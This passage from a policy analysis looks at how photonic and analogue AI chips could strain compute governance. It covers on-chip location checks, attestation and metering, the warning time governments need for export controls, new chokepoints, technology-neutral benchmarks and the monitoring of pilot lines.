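Researchers have also proposed building checks into the chips. To confirm a chip's location, a server at a known place could send it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. So if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In attestation, a chip uses such a key to sign a report of the software it is running. With metering, it counts its operations and could stop at a licensed limit.

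Signing requires digital logic and protected storage for the key, and a mesh of light guides has neither. An ordinary chip next to it could do the signing, since photonic and analogue processors need digital control circuits anyway. But the check would then confirm only where the control chip is. Engineers would have to design the two parts so that the processor works only with that control chip.

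Analogue memory also makes attestation harder. A digital chip can compute a short fingerprint of a model's weights, and changing a single bit of the weights changes the fingerprint completely. Analogue cells drift over time, so the same model could have a different fingerprint the next day. Engineers could take the fingerprint from the digital weights before writing them to the cells, but that would not work for a chip that changes its own weights as it learns.

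Metering would need the most redesign. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, and Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest option but also the weakest against a determined opponent. On an analogue chip, engineers might count readings from the converters instead.

Security circuits made in older factories would also take up more space. Ansari describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would have up to 400 million transistors, half a percent of the number in an H100. A 65-nanometre process fits roughly 2 million transistors per square millimetre, so the same blocks could take up about 200 square millimetres, as much as a whole medium-sized chip, and a designer would have to use far fewer of them.

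Checks that observe a chip from outside would also need new data. Software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only for familiar kinds of model on cooperative cloud services. A new device would have a different pattern of power use, so someone would have to record many examples before the software could recognise training on it.

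On-chip metering doesn't yet exist in a working form, even for digital chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become common.

### Warning time

The main effect of a shorter path would probably be on warning time, the period between the first visible sign of a new kind of hardware and its volume production. Recent rules show how much time governments need:

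| Measure | Period | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Adding internationally agreed changes to the US control list | December 2017 to October 2018 | 10 months |
| First rewrite of the US chip controls | October 2022 to October 2023 | 1 year |
| From a US consultation on emerging technologies to controls on design software for the newest transistors | November 2018 to August 2022 | 3 years 9 months |
| From the proposal for the EU AI Act to the first duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2025 | 4 years 4 months |
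| Developing and spreading on-chip mechanisms | Estimate | 5.5 to 8 years |

The dates in the first row come from Federal Register (2018) and refer to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinates export controls. The consultation in the third row began with a US request for comments, which *SPIE urges industry feedback on emerging technology controls* (2018) reported.

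These periods can be compared with the 20 years the imaginary device would take to reach production today, since all of them end at volume production.

| Version of the path | Whole path | Left when test-chip design starts | Left when factory process work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 years | 14.3 years | 9.7 years |
| Cautious assumptions about AI | About 11 years | About 8.7 years | About 6.8 years |
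| Thinking ten times faster, physical work also halved | 6.8 years | 5.1 years | 3.7 years |

If governments notice the device when a factory starts to develop its process, they have enough time at today's pace for any of the measures. Under the cautious assumptions, they could still write a new law, but on-chip mechanisms might come too late. In the fastest version, even an international control that takes three years and nine months would arrive slightly late. Amending an existing score takes about a year, which would be soon enough in every case, so having a legal basis in place beforehand would help a great deal.

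The time left may be somewhat longer, because the first products rarely matter much. OpenAI, for instance, expected to get most of its Jalapeño chips about a year after the first ones. A company that has to build a new factory needs several more years.

Governments can also lose time at the start of development. AI can shorten the search for a material, the simulations and the layout most, and outsiders see little of these stages. The discovery of ferroelectric hafnium oxide, for example, stayed unpublished for four years. Companies that run self-driving laboratories are likely to be at least as secretive.

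The later stages are harder to hide. The factory that makes a test chip knows about it, and others often do too, because small companies like to announce progress. Equipment makers see orders for unusual deposition or etching machines, as do the governments that license the exports. New factories need building permits, power connections and often public money. Ferroelectric Memory Company's request for state aid made its plans public years before it could sell a memory chip.

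A new device that fits an existing production line would give fewer of these signs. The hafnium oxide memory at GlobalFoundries needed only two extra masks. If a company added such a layer to a line that already made millions of chips, outsiders might learn of it from the finished product.

Announcing an export control well before it takes effect can defeat its purpose. Companies asked the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for more time to prepare for the 2022 rules. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire important manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

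### Pressure on rivals and new chokepoints

Controls on today's chips may bring new hardware sooner. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to smuggling since export controls began and argues that further measures, such as on-chip mechanisms, would probably give rival countries more reason to develop their own computing technology. Sastry and colleagues share this concern. They think China would find it extremely difficult to build a supply chain without American involvement, but if it succeeded, the United States would lose much of its ability to govern AI through chips.

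The history of EUV lithography makes this plausible. A lack of money or urgency often slowed that work, and a government that can't buy the best chips has a strong motive to supply both. But most of the money would probably go into conventional chips, because they run existing software and engineers already know that they work. A photonic or analogue processor would be a riskier investment, though attractive to a country with plenty of older factories and no EUV machines.

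New hardware can also bring new chokepoints, and governments have sometimes found these early. In August 2022 the United States introduced controls on diamond and gallium oxide wafers that had been agreed through the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division*. Both materials are semiconductors for power electronics, and NTT's self-driving laboratory was still trying to improve gallium oxide in 2026. Governments also restricted quantum computers before a commercial industry existed, according to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, which summarises an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

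Export controls work best when several countries adopt them. In January 2020 the United States restricted exports of software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and other geographic images. It could not persuade the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, to join, and the control expired three years later. If factories in twenty countries could make a photonic chip, it would be difficult for the United States to control it alone, even if American officials noticed it early.

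On-chip mechanisms might be easier to introduce in a new kind of hardware. Ansari allows four years for them to spread, part of which goes on replacing existing chips. New hardware would have no old stock to replace, so every unit could contain a location check from the beginning. However, a start-up struggling to get its device to work has little reason to add one, and customers might prefer a chip without it. Governments would probably have to require the mechanism or pay for it, and they would have influence only over manufacturers in their own or allied countries.

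### Which countries would gain

Forethought expects the gains from the chip-technology loop it describes to go mainly to the countries that host the semiconductor supply chain, including the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If AI and robots also build the factories, the advantage could shift to countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China.

New hardware made in leading factories would extend the lead of the countries that already have the best chips, and their export controls would keep working. Hardware made in older factories could spread the gains much more widely, since China has a great deal of older manufacturing capacity and Europe has some in Dresden and elsewhere.

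A country with the factories would also need the AI that designs the devices and a supply of wafers for experiments. If leading AI companies keep their best models to themselves, the United States could design a photonic accelerator first, and others could then copy it in factories they already own. The American lead might be short, because competitors would learn from a working product which approach to pursue.

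A new supply chain would favour whoever pays for it early. That may not be the United States and its allies, because a country shut out of the existing supply chain has more to gain from a new one.

### Technology-neutral metrics

A rule based on what hardware can do, not how it works, would not need rewriting for each new device. In *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk recommended that officials consider worrying capabilities as well as technical categories when they look ahead.

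NeuroBench, a set of tests for neuromorphic systems, shows how a neutral measure could work. Researchers run the same task on spiking chips, GPUs and ordinary processors, and report the accuracy, delay and energy for each. Kashif and colleagues want regulators to build on it. But its tasks include recognising handwritten digits and hand gestures, and success at these is weak evidence that a chip could train or run a large language model.

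An export regulator would need a larger task, such as producing a million words with a particular open language model at a set level of accuracy. If an H100 takes 100 seconds and a photonic machine takes 20, the photonic machine would count as five H100s. Officials could keep the existing limits by converting them to H100 equivalents, with a TPP of 4,800 corresponding to about 0.3 of an H100.

Such a test has serious drawbacks. Unlike TPP, which can be taken from a data sheet, a benchmark requires a working machine and good software. An early device might fail the test because nobody has written the programs for it, then pass easily a year later, much as better software quickly sped up Jalapeño. An exporter would also have a reason to submit poorly tuned software. Regulators could reduce this problem by testing machines themselves and repeating the test after sales begin, but they would need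 a laboratory and staff who understand the device.

Restoring the 2022 convention of counting analogue units as 8-bit would be simpler for now. The convention is crude, because it would overrate a noisy chip that can do only simple tasks, and it doesn't settle the question of speed. But it would give exporters a definite number, and BIS could add it to the existing entry in one amendment. A benchmark could then be used to settle disputed cases.

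### Watching the pilot lines

Governments could also watch pilot lines, the small production lines where a new device usually first goes through a full manufacturing process. Heim and colleagues recommend building reviews into compute rules because thresholds and lists go out of date quickly. Officials could time these reviews by what they see on pilot lines instead of relying on a fixed date.

BIS's Emerging Technology Division already uses intelligence and global trade data to assess how mature a technology is and who else can supply it. The White House's August 2026 list of critical technologies includes "future computing technologies" separately from semiconductors and quantum technologies. But that category is broad, and the list sets no limits on exports.

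Monitoring would be easiest where public money is involved. A government that subsidises a pilot line could ask for regular reports on yields, reliability tests and orders for dedicated machines. Companies would have some reason to worry about leaks, since these figures are among their most valuable secrets. To monitor rival countries, officials would have to rely on equipment exports, publications and intelligence, which become less useful once companies there can make the equipment.

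False alarms would be common. A government that had imposed controls when hafnium oxide memory reached factory samples would have burdened researchers for about twelve years with no benefit. In *Emerging Computing Paradigms and Future Security Threats*, Dable-Heath (2024) advised policymakers not to treat attacks using most new kinds of computer as a pressing concern, with the exception of quantum computing. He was writing about security attacks rather than AI training, but the same caution makes sense here.

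Officials could respond in steps. Once a test chip exists, they could work out how the scoring formula applies to the device, which takes little effort and restricts nobody. Good yields over several full runs would justify drafting a control and consulting allies. Officials could wait to impose the control until a company orders machines for volume production.
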